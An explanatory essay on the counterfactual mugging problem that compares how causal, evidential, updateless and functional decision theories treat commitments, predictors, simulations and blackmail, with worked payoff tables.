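A commitment that you have only a one in ten chance of keeping is still worth $495. Eve needs a far more reliable one. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with noticing that if she had even an independent one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

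In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the stronger claim that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind herself. He attributes this claim to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they write that lacking the ability is not a deficiency in rationality. On Schwarz's version, an ideal causal decision theorist who knew of Omega's deal early enough to bind herself would pay the $100 on tails, but only to carry out her earlier plan.

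### Plans you can choose but can't carry out

"Pay if asked" is the best plan beforehand, but a follower of CDT who isn't bound to it won't carry it out. This looks like a failure of dynamic consistency. A theory is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it still recommends following the plan it judged best in advance. Schwarz discusses such failures in another post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which responds to a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

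Ahmed's example is Newcomb Insurance. You first choose one or two boxes, as in Newcomb's problem, but the open box is empty and the closed one contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box. Before you see what is inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The four possible plans have these results:

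| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The last plan beats the first in both columns, and the second beats the third in both columns. Anyone choosing a whole plan by CDT would therefore avoid betting that the predictor was right. But when the time comes to bet, you are almost certain that it was right, so you should bet that it was. Nothing you learn between the two choices explains the change.

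Schwarz doesn't think this is obviously a flaw in CDT. You have direct control only over the choice in front of you, and you should treat your later choices like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, evaluating a whole plan assumes that you control every step of it, which you don't unless you can bind yourself.

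This reply carries over quite well to Omega's offer. Before the toss, an unbound agent can see that "pay if asked" is the best plan, but she can't make her later self follow it. If she signs Nesov's contract, CDT recommends paying on tails, and the conflict disappears. It is harder to settle whether a person should regard her own future choices as someone else's, and critics of CDT think the mismatch between the best plan and the later choice itself counts against the theory.

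### The deadline is the prediction

So far "before the toss" has been shorthand for the time when binding is worthwhile, but for CDT the moment that matters is when Omega examines you. Suppose Omega examines you and makes its prediction on Monday, then tosses the coin on Tuesday and hides it under a cup. On Wednesday, before anyone lifts the cup, you first hear about the deal and someone offers you Nesov's contract.

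Heads and tails are still equally likely as far as you know, but the prediction is out of your reach. If *m* is your probability that Omega predicted payment, then

U(sign) = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × *m* × $10,000 = $5,000*m* − $50

U(don't sign) = ½ × $0 + ½ × *m* × $10,000 = $5,000*m*

Signing leaves you $50 worse off than not signing, whatever *m* is, so CDT recommends not signing. EDT recommends signing, because signing is strong evidence that Omega predicted you would. If Omega predicts perfectly, the expected value under EDT is still $4,950 for signing and $0 for not signing.

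Reverse the order, so that the coin is already under the cup but Omega has yet to examine you, and CDT recommends signing, since your signature can still affect the prediction. The advice of the two theories is as follows:

| Your situation | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Omega hasn't examined you, result unknown | Bind | Bind |
| Omega has examined you, result unknown | Don't bind | Bind |
| You know it was tails, and you aren't bound | Refuse | Refuse |

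Someone who follows EDT loses her reason to commit when she learns the result, while someone who follows CDT can lose hers earlier, without learning anything about the coin. This difference doesn't show up in Nesov's story because you hear about the deal and the result together.

Meacham makes the same point about Newcomb's problem with an extreme case in which the predictor makes its prediction before you are born. Nothing you do during your life can influence the prediction, so if you follow CDT, you will take both boxes and get only the $1,000, even if you are perfectly able to bind yourself. Likewise, if Omega based its prediction on facts fixed at your birth, CDT would never give you a reason to commit to paying, however early you thought of it.

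This also limits what a follower of CDT would want her commitment to cover. Suppose she binds herself at the age of 30. She has good reason to include any Omega that examines her after that, but she gains nothing by committing now if Omega has already made its prediction from her school records. According to CDT, the ideal contract would therefore require payment only if Omega made its prediction after she signed.

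Neal's (2026) recent defence of CDT, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, treats timing similarly. His version of Newcomb's problem gives participants plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. He describes realistic predictors that would exploit statistical patterns in how people choose and would be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. He argues that people facing these predictors should take both boxes. Neal also considers the prisoner's dilemma, voting and Newcomb Insurance, but doesn't set out to analyse the counterfactual mugging. His argument that you can't change what is in a filled box applies at least as strongly to Omega's offer after tails, when there is no box that might still contain a prize.

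### Binding yourself just in case

If CDT favours early commitment, perhaps you should commit now, before hearing from any predictor. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends this for Newcomb's problem, saying that we should all turn ourselves into people who take one box, even if we never expect to face the choice.

Schwarz objects that other predictors might punish the same disposition. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the closed box only if she has worked out that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, but people disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and people disposed to take two get $1,001,000. He sees no reason to think either predictor is more far-fetched than the other.

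A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a similar character, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Nesov replied that you needn't commit to giving money to everyone who asks, only to paying in exactly the situation he described. This answers the problem of impostors but not No-mega, because No-mega rewards people who would refuse in exactly that situation.

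Whether to commit in advance then depends on which predictor you are more likely to meet. Let *n* be the probability that it is No-mega, and 1 − *n* the probability that it is Omega. Committing gains you $4,950 on average with Omega and costs you $10,000 with No-mega, so it is worthwhile if

$4,950 × (1 − *n*) > $10,000 × *n*

which means that *n* must be below about 33 per cent. Someone who has heard from a reliable source that Omega is coming can easily meet that condition. Without such information, it is hard to say what *n* should be, and CDT gives no general instruction to become a payer.

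### If Omega keeps coming back

CDT can recommend paying after tails, even without a contract, if Omega returns and tosses a new coin each time. Paying today may then cause you to win a prize later, in the same world and as the same person. Neal excludes this kind of motive from Newcomb's problem by requiring that participants have no reason to influence future predictions. Nesov similarly stipulates that you will never see Omega again.

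Suppose Omega expects you to pay if you paid the last time it asked. Paying $100 today then gives you a good record for the next round. If another round is certain, it brings an even chance of heads and a $10,000 prize, so the good record is worth at least $5,000. If another round has probability *d*, paying is worthwhile when $5,000 × *d* is more than $100, which means any probability above 2 per cent. This reasoning requires a new coin toss each round. If Omega kept asking for money because of the same toss, there would be no future chance of heads, and each payment would be another loss.

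If Omega foresees your actual choices instead of relying on your record, paying today helps only if it makes you more likely to pay in future, perhaps through habit or because you treat today's payment as a precedent. Even that may fail when the number of rounds is known. An agent who strictly follows CDT will refuse in the last round, since nothing comes after it, and Omega will foresee this. Paying in the round before therefore can't win her the last prize, so she refuses then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

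If she can bind herself, she has a cheaper option than paying today. This coin has already landed tails, so she can keep the $100 and sign a contract to pay from the next toss onwards, as long as she signs before Omega makes its next prediction.

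## Could you be the predictor's simulation?

A causal decision theorist refuses to pay after tails because nothing she does then can affect the prize. That assumes she knows she is the real person with the $100. But Omega could predict her choice by running an exact copy of her mind and seeing how it responds to the request. The copy would also hear that the coin landed tails, believe it had $100, and wonder whether to hand it over, so she can't tell from her own experience whether she is the real person or the copy.

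On heads, the copy's answer causes Omega to pay or withhold the $10,000. If you might be the copy, CDT can therefore recommend paying without any change to its formula.

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer discuss this argument for Newcomb's problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, and cite a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as one of its sources. If you are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and if you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. If you think the two are equally likely, the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking two.

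### A causal reason to pay

Suppose first that Omega simulates you only if the coin lands heads. Let *s* be your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the copy, and suppose that you want the real person to have the money either way. Refusing is worth nothing, and

value of paying = *s* × $10,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100

Paying is better when *s* is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If *s* is one half, paying gains an expected $4,950, the same as committing before the toss. The figures match because exactly one person hears the request on each result of the coin, the copy on heads and the real person on tails, so your credence in being the copy equals the prior probability of heads.

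The argument also works if Omega is fallible. Suppose that on heads it simulates you with probability *r*, and otherwise tosses a second coin to decide whether to award the prize. For every real request there are on average *r* simulated ones, so *s* is *r*/(1 + *r*), and paying is better when *r* is above 1 per cent. An Omega that simulates you 1 per cent of the time and guesses the rest of the time is right 50.5 per cent of the time, which is also the accuracy at which committing in advance breaks even.

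The simulation argument makes it harder to call Omega honest, because a copy in the heads world is falsely told that the coin landed tails. One reply is that Omega doesn't assert anything by running a simulation, just as a flight simulator doesn't lie to a pilot about her altitude. But then you can trust the announcement only if you already know that you are real. Nesov wants you to be certain that the coin landed tails, and if you are, *s* is zero and you should refuse according to CDT. So the simulation argument gives a causal decision theorist a reason to pay only by rejecting part of Nesov's set-up.

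### When Omega simulates you on tails as well

Omega might run the simulation before it tosses the coin. A copy of you would then hear the request whichever way the coin lands, and the real you would also hear it if the coin lands tails. If you hear the request, how likely is it that you are the copy in the heads world?

This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Researchers put a volunteer to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

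Halfers say the probability of heads is one half, because Sleeping Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once and so learns nothing new about the coin by waking. Thirders say it is one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. In general, a halfer keeps her prior for each result and divides it evenly among the positions she might occupy given that result. A thirder also takes account of how many such positions each result produces.

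Here is how the two rules apply to Omega's offer, with a prize of *g* dollars:

| Who you might be | Effect of your paying | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy, after heads | The real person gains *g* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The copy, after tails | None | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The real person, after tails | You lose $100 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The following derivation is this report's own. For an agent who follows CDT,

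thirder's value of paying = ⅓ × *g* − ⅓ × $100

halfer's value of paying = ½ × *g* − ¼ × $100

The thirder pays when *g* is above $100, which is also when committing beforehand is worthwhile. The halfer pays when *g* is above $50. With a $60 prize, she expects to gain $5 by paying, but a policy of paying loses an average of $20 per toss, since it wins $60 on half of all tosses and loses $100 on the other half. At Nesov's stakes both pay, so the disagreement matters only for much smaller prizes.

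The halfer wrongly gives the $100 loss a weight of only one quarter, because she thinks that if the coin landed tails, she may well be the copy, whose answer costs nothing. But the copy and the real person answer alike, so whenever she pays as the copy on tails, the real person pays too. CDT leaves out that loss because neither answer causes the other.

EDT does take it into account, since her answer is evidence of what the other will do. Under EDT, a halfer therefore gives the loss a weight of one half and pays when *g* is above $100. A thirder gives it a weight of two thirds and pays only when *g* is above $200, so she turns down some good offers. The lowest prize worth paying for under each combination is:

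| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $50 | $100 |
| EDT | $100 | $200 |

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general result that supports the CDT row. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when you are.) The result concerns additive games, in which each answer's contribution to the payout doesn't depend on the other answers, and no answer changes how often you are asked or what you know when you are. A thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante expected payout in every such game, but a halfer who follows CDT fails to do so in some of them. Omega's game with one copy is additive, because only the copy's answer matters on heads and only the real person's matters on tails.

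Conitzer warns against concluding that the thirder has the right probability for heads, using a game in which a volunteer wakes three times, with no memory of the other awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she expects to press the same button at both of the other awakenings, then whichever button it is, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

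A biased coin now decides which game she plays. With 99 per cent probability she plays the game just described, and otherwise she gets $100 for each press of Left. If she knows the odds, she still presses Right every time and averages $99. If she has the odds backwards, she presses Left and averages $201. She makes more money with a false belief about the coin, so the thirder's success with Omega is at best weak evidence that her credences are correct.

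### How far the approach extends

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether CDT can reach the ex ante best policy in predictor problems generally, if the agent has suitable beliefs about who it is. They look for policies that are ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow the policy has no causal reason to depart from it. Their agents may randomise, for example by paying with 70 per cent probability.

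The answer depends on how the predictor's behaviour varies with your policy. In the simplest case, you can reproduce that behaviour exactly by running some number of copies of yourself and applying a rule to their answers. For example, if Omega's chance of awarding the prize is the square of your probability of paying, you can model it as running two copies and awarding the prize only if both pay. Thirding over all the copies then makes the ex ante best policy ratifiable.

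Many predictors don't fit a simulation model exactly. If the prediction varies continuously with the policy, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation models can approximate the predictor as closely as you like, and that some sequence of ratifiable policies in those models approaches the best policies in the original problem. If the prediction is also differentiable, the agent can do without a simulation model and instead assign some credence to being the predictor, weighted by how its behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues call this method Generalised Generalised Thirding and prove that it makes every ex ante best policy ratifiable.

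But a ratifiable policy need not be a good one. A policy is ratifiable as long as the agent's ex ante expected utility doesn't slope upwards from it in the direction of any available act. A level slope is enough, so a low point can qualify as well as a high one. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time. The 88 per cent policy is the best of all possible policies, and the 36 per cent policy is the worst.

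The same thing can happen with Omega. Suppose it runs two copies on heads and none on tails, and awards the $10,000 only if both copies pay. If you expect the other copy to pay, you have a good causal reason to pay. If you expect it to refuse, your paying can't win the prize and might cost you $100, so CDT recommends refusing. Both policies are ratifiable, although paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. If the prize were only $60, paying would still be ratifiable for a thirder, even though it would lose $20 on average.

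Sudden jumps cause a worse failure. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a demon gives you a bottle of wine. The demon has poisoned the wine if it predicted any chance, however small, that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you believe that the wine is safe, so as the real person you would gain by drinking. If you are instead the demon's prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink anyway. You therefore expect to gain by drinking if you give any credence to being the real person. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable way of assigning the credences avoids this. "Reasonable" here means roughly that you take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy of yourself, and give no credence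 to situations that your policy rules out.

The positive results also require the copy and the real person to randomise independently. In another example, you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor puts $3 in whichever box your copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If your random choices always match your copy's, any box you take will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, each box has a 50% chance of holding $3 and costs $1, so CDT recommends taking one.

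Cooper and colleagues don't discuss the counterfactual mugging by name, but it fits their framework. If Omega's chance of predicting payment equals your probability of paying, that chance changes without sudden jumps, and paying is the only ratifiable policy for any prize above $100. This result requires you to give some credence to being Omega's prediction in the heads world, even though you have just heard that the coin landed tails. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow such beliefs, because otherwise a trivial difference between two twins, such as the colour of their shoes, could stop each from thinking she might be the other, and the method would fail.

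### What the copy wants

The calculations so far have assumed that the copy wants the real person to have the $10,000. The copy won't receive the money, and may stop existing as soon as it answers. If you care only about your own future, an accurate copy of you cares only about its own, and has nothing to gain by paying. Omega will then correctly predict that you would refuse.

At Nesov's stakes, though, a little concern for the real person is enough to make paying better. Suppose *s* is one half and the copy values a dollar for the real person at *k* times a dollar for itself. If the copy doesn't mind losing its simulated $100, paying is better when *k* is above 1/100. If it minds as much as you would mind losing real money, *k* has to be above 1/50.

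The problem disappears for someone who plans to give any winnings to a hospital. The copy and the real person then both want the hospital to have the money, and neither cares who hands it over. People who want the money for themselves have to decide whether "myself" includes the person Omega copied. CDT can't settle that, because it takes an agent's values as given.

### Predictors that don't simulate

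Omega could instead predict your answer from your school records or from knowing which decision theory you follow. Neither method creates a simulated person who hears the request, so you have no ordinary reason to doubt that you are the real one. The simulation argument then no longer applies, and CDT recommends refusing, even though the prize and the accuracy of the prediction haven't changed.

Doubt about your identity isn't enough by itself either. Imagine that Omega predicts your choice from your school records, while a friend with no connection to Omega runs a copy of you whenever the coin lands heads. You may then think you are equally likely to be the copy or the real person. But the copy's answer doesn't affect the prize, so paying gains nothing if you are the copy and costs $100 if you are real. CDT recommends refusing because paying has an expected cost of $50.

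Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with a prediction even when the predictor doesn't simulate you. They reason that whether you could be a given thing should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions, and a perfect prediction always matches your choice. This is harder to accept when the prediction is a line in Omega's notebook, because text can match your answer without having any beliefs about the coin.

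Their general method also doesn't fully determine your credences. In Nesov's case, you could think you are equally likely to be the real person or the prediction, and suppose that your answer fully determines what Omega predicts. Or you could be two-thirds confident that you are the prediction, and suppose that paying instead of refusing raises the chance of the prize by only 50 percentage points. With either set of beliefs, CDT recommends paying when the prize is above $100. No evidence about the world favours either set, so they look more like a way of rewriting the ex ante calculation in causal terms than like real opinions about who you are.

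## Which decision theories pay without a commitment, and how?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying Omega even if you first hear of the deal after the coin has landed tails. It evaluates your answer using the probabilities you held before the toss, so the heads world still counts. Functional decision theory (FDT), on the most natural reading, also recommends paying, as does a theory that Meacham proposed in 2010. None of these recommendations depends on your having made a commitment or suspecting that you are a simulation.

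### The missing theory

When Nesov's problem began to circulate in 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He discussed a version in which Omega asks for $1,000 and the prize is $1 million, and thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer. A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent who uses it would not choose to replace it. An agent who refuses to pay fails this test if it expects many such offers, because it would choose to become an agent who pays. But Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory that gives this answer.

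He said the obstacle was that by the time Omega asks, he already knows the prize is out of reach. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though he did know. He had no formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on the decision he would make in another.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) estimates that the theory handles 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems its author had seen in the literature. An agent using the theory works out what would follow if its calculation had a certain result, given certain facts. If those facts include the coin landing tails, paying only loses the agent $100. The post adds that Nesov and Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, may have solved one of the problems the theory left open.

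### Dai's algorithm

Dai set out his proposal, later known as UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns the AI's decision as output. S is a fixed mathematical object, like the procedure for long division. The question is which output S should return for each input.

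Dai looks at what depends on the output of the decision procedure S. If S returns "pay" for some input, then every program that runs S on that input, or runs a different procedure whose results always match those of S, receives "pay". Dai calls these the logical consequences of the choice, and the theory uses them to account for predictors. Omega might never run S, but if its method reliably gives the same answer as S, its prediction depends on what S returns.

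He then treats the physical world as a program that runs S at some point. The AI has preferences about how this program turns out. If the AI doesn't know which of several programs describes its world, it can give each one a probability and a utility.

For Omega's offer, a single short program is enough. Dai has Omega ask for the money on heads, so his labels are the reverse of Nesov's. With Nesov's labels, the program works like this:

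```
Start with a balance of $100.

If the coin lands tails:
    if S("tails") is "pay", subtract $100.

If the coin lands heads:
    if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") is "pay", add $10,000.
```

S("tails") is what S returns when it receives the news that the coin landed tails. This one answer matters in both branches. On tails it determines whether the AI hands over the money, and on heads it determines what Omega predicts. If Omega predicts perfectly, the AI ends up with these balances:

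| Output of S("tails") | Balance after tails | Balance after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 |

S chooses the output with the highest expected utility over both branches:

value of "pay" = ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050

value of "refuse" = ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

The difference is $4,950, the same as the value of committing before the toss. S has made no commitment, but after hearing "tails", S does the calculation that someone deciding whether to commit would have done before the toss.

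Dai's argument requires only that returning "pay" make it sufficiently more likely that Omega predicts "pay", so Omega can be fallible. S estimates that increase using what Dai calls a mathematical intuition subroutine, which forms beliefs about the results of calculations that S hasn't carried out. Dai treats the subroutine as a placeholder, because nobody knew how to build one in general. Not knowing how to build it matters little in Nesov's story, because Nesov stipulates that Omega can tell what you would do.

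### How an updateless agent learns

S knows that the coin landed tails but still gives the heads branch a weight of one half. In most situations, however, S behaves just like an agent that updates on what it learns.

The reason is that a branch can affect the choice only if something in it depends on the output. Suppose that Omega gives everyone $10,000 on heads, whatever it predicts. The heads branch then adds the same $5,050 to both options:

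value of "pay" = ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050

value of "refuse" = ½ × $100 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,100

S now keeps its $100. An agent that updated on tails would also refuse, but it would calculate the advantage of refusing as $100 instead of $50. Dai points out that S can ignore any branch that doesn't depend on its output, so it never has to set that branch's probability to zero.

In his second example, S makes good predictions in the same way. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and a program draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, S sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, which rewards accurate estimates.

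Suppose the first ball is red. S has to choose the output for the input "one red ball so far", and that output affects the score only in runs that begin with a red ball. The second ball is red in 4/9 of those runs, so the best output is 4/9, the same number that ordinary updating gives.

UDT departs from ordinary updating only when your response to what you observed affects what happens in situations where you would have observed something else. Omega creates that link by basing the heads payment on how you would respond if the coin landed tails.

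### Choosing every answer together

Dai's first version evaluates one output for one input at a time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game in which this can go wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices don't match, the agent gets nothing.

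Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it would have asked for $20 on tails. Asking for $20 is then worth $4 on average, while asking for $10 is worth $8. The agent asks for $10, and would do the same on tails for the same reason. It receives $10 instead of $20 because it treated its answer on the other side of the coin as fixed.

In 2010 Dai repaired this by having the agent choose all its answers together. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version formally. Let *f* be a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and let *E* be a full history of the programs the agent cares about. The expected utility of following the rule is

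EU(*f*) = the sum, over every history *E*, of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that history *E* would occur if the agent followed rule *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent first finds the rule with the highest expected utility, which McAllister calls *f*\*. When it receives an input X, it returns *f*\*(X).

The agent finds *f*\* using only the prior, then looks up the output that *f*\* assigns to its observation. In the coin game, asking for $20 on both results is worth $20, asking for $10 on both is worth $10, and asking for a different amount on each result is worth nothing. The agent therefore asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

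Omega's offer is simpler because only one input calls for a choice:

| Rule for the input "tails" | Result on tails | Result on heads | EU(*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best rule is to pay. When the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it finds the entry for "tails" and hands over $100. Dai's original version gives the same result because the agent has only one answer to choose and so has nothing to coordinate.

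A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests imagining that the AI's creator had enough time to write a table listing the best output for every input. The AI should return the table's entry for the input it has received, which it can work out even if the table was never written. A creator writing the table before the toss would put "pay" beside "tails". LessWrong similarly describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make.

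Those commitments can be unpleasant. In LessWrong's example, Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He then steals a small amount. Carrying out the threat now would only make her worse off, so CDT recommends letting it go. UDT recommends carrying it out if Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who follows through, because such a person rarely has to act on the threat. Like the agent who pays Omega, Alice accepts a loss in her actual situation because her disposition to do so benefits her in other possible situations.

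### Two changes are needed

UDT pays because it evaluates a rule instead of a single act and does not condition on the observation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli use causal graphs to distinguish these two features.

Their graphs have one variable for what the agent does and another for the rule that determines it. An accurate prediction depends on the rule. They work through a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but the same analysis applies to Omega's offer. This table shows how much better paying is than refusing when you assess the choice by its causal effects:

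| What you evaluate | Conditioning on tails | Not conditioning on tails |
|---|---|---|
| The act | −$100 | −$50 |
| The decision rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

The top left entry is the usual CDT answer. In the bottom left, you choose a rule but still condition on tails. Changing your rule from "refuse" to "pay" changes what Omega predicts, but the prediction earns you money only if the coin lands heads, and you have already excluded those worlds. MacDermott and colleagues warn that choosing a policy while conditioning on observations "will not have the desired effect", and they find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which it would make any difference.

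The top right entry shows that the second change doesn't work alone either. If you ignore the news about the coin, you expect to lose the $100 only half the time. But handing over the money doesn't influence Omega's prediction, so it still can't gain you anything. EDT does no better with this combination. You can hand over the $100 only if Omega asks for it, so if you learn that you pay, you also learn that the coin landed tails, and EDT again gives the heads payment no weight.

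*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* classifies six theories. A theory can assess choices by what they are evidence for, their physical effects or their logical effects, and each kind has an updateful and an updateless form. In the transparent-box problem, the three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes and the updateless ones recommend taking one. Similarly, the updateless theories recommend paying Omega and the updateful ones recommend refusing, provided the prediction depends on the agent's rule in the way each theory takes into account. Even a causal decision theorist will pay if she makes both changes and Omega's prediction is a physical effect of the rule she chooses.

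### What functional decision theory adds

That last condition can fail when the prediction comes from an older version of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a problem called retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he takes the code, but before he decides, the AI can modify itself to refuse.

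If the original code describes an AI that would make this change, the researcher will foresee the refusal and leave the AI alone. But an agent that reasons causally believes it cannot affect the researcher's prediction, because he is working from an earlier copy of its code. Soares and Fallenstein show that making the agent updateless doesn't help if it still considers only physical causes. An agent following CDT might pay $49 million to avoid the modification, because it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway and would then rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

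FDT handles this by treating the prediction and the act as results of the same calculation. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other will too, provided it works properly, even though neither display causes the other. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. When an FDT agent considers a different choice, she imagines that everything based on the same calculation also changes, including predictions already made.

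Their formula can be written as

FDT(P, G, *x*) = the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for her observation and V for the value of the outcome. The "do" instruction sets a variable to a chosen value, as in Sjölander's causal model. CDT sets the agent's physical act and conditions on *x*. FDT sets the output of her decision procedure for *x*, using *x* only to identify which output she is choosing, without conditioning on it.

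The weak point is G, because researchers can discover causal connections through observation and experiment but have no comparable methods for logical ones. *Functional Decision Theory* describes this as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The agent also has to reason about what would follow if a calculation had a different result, which is impossible.

MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. LessWrong quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of graphs either, and hopes for an approach based on conditioning under uncertainty about logical facts. These disagreements don't affect the answer to Nesov's problem, because the problem description specifies the connection between your choice and Omega's prediction.

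### Does FDT have to pay Omega?

*Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, never mentions the counterfactual mugging, but its formula can be applied to the problem. Setting the output for "Omega asks me for $100 after tails" to "pay" gives an expected $4,950, and setting it to "refuse" gives zero, so FDT recommends paying.

The formula chooses a single output, but the authors prefer a version that chooses a whole policy. They expect the difference to matter only in problems with several agents. It can't matter here, because the agent has only one answer to choose.

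They also write, more generally, that "FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act". Almost everyone would precommit to paying Omega, which suggests that FDT agents pay without a commitment.

In one of their examples, the agent is supposed to accept a much larger loss than $100. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1 million, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but with probability 0.0009 she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. Someone disposed to pay therefore always faces blackmail and loses $1,000, while someone disposed to refuse loses $1 million with probability 0.0009, or $900 on average.

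FDT recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer because refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* applies this advice even to someone who is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, although refusing will now lose her $1 million and paying would lose her only $1,000. The average gain from being a refuser is only $100, and most of it lies in worlds where no letter arrived. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can hardly object to giving Omega $100 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads.

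FDT could still recommend refusing, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's model of the world, P, to be a probability distribution that she has updated on her observations so far. If P already assigns a probability of 1 to tails, the heads payment disappears from the formula. This seems contrary to their intention when the agent learns the result from the request itself, since they put such observations in *x*. But the formula doesn't specify which older facts P may include, so someone who learned the result last week, before hearing of Omega's offer, could apply it either way.

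### Plans you made and plans you would have made

Several philosophers had already questioned whether a rational agent must evaluate each choice afresh. Their theories resemble UDT but differ in how much must happen before Omega arrives for the agent to pay.

Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent pays only if she has actually made a plan to do so. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if a fresh assessment would favour something else. If she considers Omega's offer before the toss and resolves to pay, she pays on tails without needing a contract or a penalty. Under CDT, she should break that resolution. But an agent who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed has no resolution to keep, so resolute choice gives her no reason to pay. She might have a reason if she had resolved long ago to follow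 whatever plan she would have made for any situation, but that earlier resolution is also an actual plan.

David Gauthier proposed constrained maximisation to explain why self-interested people should keep their agreements. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate with her, as long as this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. Since others can often recognise this disposition, she gets opportunities that a less trustworthy person would miss. She need not have thought about a particular bargain in advance, but she must already have the disposition when others assess her.

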